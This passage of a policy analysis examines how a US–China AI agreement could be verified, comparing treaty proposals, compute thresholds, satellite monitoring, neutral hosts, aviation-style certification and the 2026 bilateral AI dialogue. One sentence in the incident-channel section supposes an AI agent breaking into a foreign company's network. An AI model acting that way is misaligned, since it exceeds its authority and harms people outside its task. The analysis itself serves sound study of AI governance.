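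States would have an incentive to join because those whose AI regulation the agency had not certified would be unable to import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, so a few governments could enforce the ban. He expects the project to take years or decades, and concedes that it would make much less sense if developers no longer needed huge amounts of computing power in one place.

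Some of the conditions this plan relied on have changed since 2024. It assumed that frontier AI regulation was settled policy in the United States, but President Trump revoked the main executive order in January 2025, and the United States later dropped out of the network's joint tests. The offer of chips may also have become less attractive. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence, because it wants to develop its own. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, and he has an interest in making the export limits look successful. But a country that plans to do without American chips has less reason to accept inspectors in return for them.

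*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop the development of AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. Scher and Abecassis's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes such AI would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The team reasons that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

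The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would rule out repeating DeepSeek-R1's training run, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A single hidden cluster below that limit could train a small model that ought to have had approval, but could not quickly train one of the banned size. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of these operations a second, so 16 chips working at half their top speed manage about 8 × 10^15. At that rate they would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10^24. Someone who linked many such clusters could go much faster, so inspectors would have to search for networks of small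 sites as well as large buildings.

Under the scheme proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside them. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to enforce a separate ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist. The scheme still indicates how much inspection a sceptical expert would want before trusting either country to stop.

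Both designs leave the agency vulnerable to its most powerful members. On a two-member council, the United States or China could block action against itself unless the rules barred members from voting on their own cases. The IAEA's remedy for refusals is to refer them to a board of governments, and that remedy would be even weaker here if a member could vote on its own case. Barring that vote would let one rival judge the other.

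### What satellites can check

Since the 1970s, American and Soviet or Russian arms-control agreements have let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means". This monitoring can continue even if the host expels inspectors. New START forbade each side to interfere with it or to hide weapons in ways that would defeat it.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government at first said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Satellites were enough to detect the violation, but correcting it required a change of leadership in Moscow.

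Intelligence also helped after the New START inspections stopped. Early in 2024 the US State Department reported that it could not verify how many warheads Russia had deployed, but judged that Russia had not gone significantly above the limit in 2023. That judgment is much weaker than an inspector's count, but better than what anyone can now report about Iran's uranium.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies would help locate the world's AI chips. Other sources would include supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", which a state can demand at a place it suspects. The treaty would also support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither country would have to take the technical body's word.

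Satellites are better suited to monitoring missile silos than AI. They can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, which give a rough idea of its size, but they can't show whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. An intelligence agency could learn that from a spy or an intercepted message, but other governments could seldom check its evidence.

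An AI agency could publish commercial satellite pictures as evidence of undeclared data centres, and any government could check that evidence. In 2021 academic researchers in California found more than a hundred new missile silos under construction in western China by studying pictures that anyone could buy.

### A neutral country as host

In a neutral country, neither rival's police can enter the building, seize the records or arrest an inspector. Singapore and Switzerland are natural candidates because both earn part of their income from being safe places for foreign business, and neither has a frontier developer to protect. Singapore has also led all three of the testing network's joint exercises, so it has people who can do the work. Switzerland has hosted arms talks for decades, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2025 to negotiate over tariffs.

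An institution shared by two hostile states can keep working if it sits in a neutral country. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, created in 1981 to settle financial disputes after the hostage crisis, sits in The Hague. Each government appoints three of its nine judges, the other three come from other countries, and the two governments share the cost. In 1984 two of the Iranian judges assaulted a Swedish colleague. The tribunal suspended its hearings, then resumed its work after Iran replaced the two men. It has since dealt with thousands of claims.

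Iran could not avoid the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's awards by withdrawing, because it had put money into an account that paid successful American claimants. An AI inspectorate would lack this advantage. If a developer's government stopped sending models to a test centre in Singapore, the centre would have no models to test.

A company's base in a neutral country can also hide foreign control. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought it and had many of its machines use codes they could break. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists from the *Washington Post* and two European broadcasters published the story in February 2020. Later that year a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence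 service had known since 1993 and benefited from the information.

The customers had bought from a Swiss company partly because Switzerland was neutral. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western connections and were never customers, so Swiss neutrality convinced mainly countries that had no good way to check the company's neutrality. An AI test centre would have to convince China, which now has a documented reason to ask who owns every supplier, who employs the technicians and what the host's intelligence service knows.

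The rival states could answer some of those questions by building and guarding the site together, as in the proposal for a mutually verified data centre. But the host could still control who enters the country. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, a visa to address the UN General Assembly in New York, despite its agreement with the UN on access to the headquarters, and the Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. An AI centre's computers would be harder to move, so it would need a second site from the start, with copies of the equipment.

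One side may also stop regarding a country as neutral. After Switzerland joined the European Union's sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused in August 2022 to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow. Singapore has a similar difficulty because it trades heavily with China and lets the American navy use its port. In a crisis over Taiwan, China and the United States would each press it to take sides.

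Washington and Beijing would also have to let models leave home, at least in encrypted form, which their export laws could prevent.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The least intrusive design requires a developer to share its secrets only with its own government. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Each state would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check that the state's laws and regulator met an agreed standard, so no foreign inspector would need to see a model's weights. Other states would refuse imports whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and might also refuse to sell that jurisdiction specialised chips.

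Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, states accept each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the issuing state meets international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration also makes its own assessments. If it finds that a country's regulator falls short, that country's airlines cannot add new routes to the United States.

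This penalty has changed what governments do. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating fifteen months later, after India had hired more inspectors. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and took more than two years to recover it. The FAA did not have to inspect every Mexican aircraft, and Mexican airlines could not end the process by dismissing an auditor. But the United States was rating partners with smaller markets, and India could hardly have grounded American airlines to force improvements at the FAA.

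The record of shared inspection between the largest powers is less encouraging. Regulators around the world had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. China's regulator had technical questions to settle and relations with Washington were poor, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay each caused.

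Governments continued to recognise each other's aircraft certifications after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but several stopped relying on the FAA alone and reviewed the aircraft themselves. States that recognise each other's AI audits would need the same right to conduct their own review after an accident. Without it, recognition would fail when a country most wanted an independent check.

The United States and China already accept outside reviews of their laws in the sensitive field of money laundering. Both belong to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against it and publishes assessments of how well each member enforces them. Assessors come from other governments and international bodies, and countries with serious gaps go on a public list that makes banks cautious. The assessors study the regulator much more than any single bank. A similar arrangement for AI would study the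 regulator much more than any single developer, so a government that helped a developer conceal a training run would still pass if its laws and paperwork were good.

The United States currently has little to certify at the federal level. The White House accord is voluntary, and the state laws cover different duties and take effect on different dates. China has binding rules on AI services, but its regulators answer to the Communist Party, and a foreign assessor would struggle to tell whether they could rule against a company the party wanted to protect.

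*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests a compromise in which developers above a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. The network of government institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. This would provide a common test for recognition, but it would also give an international network a power over American companies that no American institute now has.

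The table compares the precedents and what each would require for AI.

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays the inspectors? | Who can keep one out? | What follows a refusal? | What would AI need from Washington and Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Both governments, through a joint commission and equal shares | Either, through its seats on the commission | The other side may suspend or end the agreement | Entry for the rival's officials, and a third party to rule out collusion |
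| New START | Each government, for its own team | The host, on narrow grounds | The other side stops too; satellites remain | Entry for the rival's officials, and a way to hide secrets from them |
| Euratom | The European Commission | The Commission, after consulting the state once | A court order, then penalties for the company | A court that both would obey |
| Neutral site, on the model of the Iran–US tribunal | Both governments appoint members and share the cost | The host, through visas | The work continues only if the material is already there | Permission to send models abroad |
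| Aviation certification | Each state, for its own companies; a UN agency or a trading partner audits the regulator | The state, for its own inspectors | The country loses market access | Binding national rules, and a market that both fear losing |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to any inspection. China's foreign ministry announced in May 2026 that the two governments would start an official dialogue (Ma, Wang and Chen, *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, within the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent also proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc,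 *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), which keeps the talks simpler but removes the incentive on which Belfield's agency depends.

During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed on the dialogue and on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reprints both governments' accounts. Both give the purpose of the dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither passage mentions inspection, audits or access to models. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI, although *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had agreed on the American term. This difference is harmless, but the two governments also published different accounts of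 their 2022 agreement on company audits, where the wording mattered much more.

The White House has not defined what counts as an incident. If an American developer's AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network, each government could decide for itself whether to report it, and neither would have the right to check the other's report. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". That position rules out an agency with authority over American developers, and probably also an organisation that certifies the American government.

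The November exchanges added subjects to discuss but no means of verification. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the nearest either government has come to the subject of audits, but it concerns only testing methods and does not oblige anyone to hand over a model or even a test result.

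Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne. Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Such a promise is unusually hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see inside a military command system, and even then could not tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or just pressed a button. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad.

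Vladimir Putin joined them that day for a three-way meeting, which produced a declaration on peace and nuclear risks. It promises a dialogue but sets no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the joint statement towards limiting nuclear arsenals or managing their risks.

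Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first cut their arsenals deeply before it will negotiate, but an omission from one speech is slight evidence of a new policy. The Arms Control Association says China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and that China declined to continue because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue could end for the same reason. It is also currently part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

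Within those limits, the exchange on testing is the most practical place to start. The Chinese and American institutes could each run the same published tests on one open-weight model from each country, such as Kimi K3 and gpt-oss, and release their scores and settings on the same day. Large differences would show where the institutes' methods or honesty diverged, and neither government would have to admit an inspector or share a secret. A similar first clause for the incident channel could let the country that receives a warning ask for specified logs within a fixed number of days. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December, though AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariffs.
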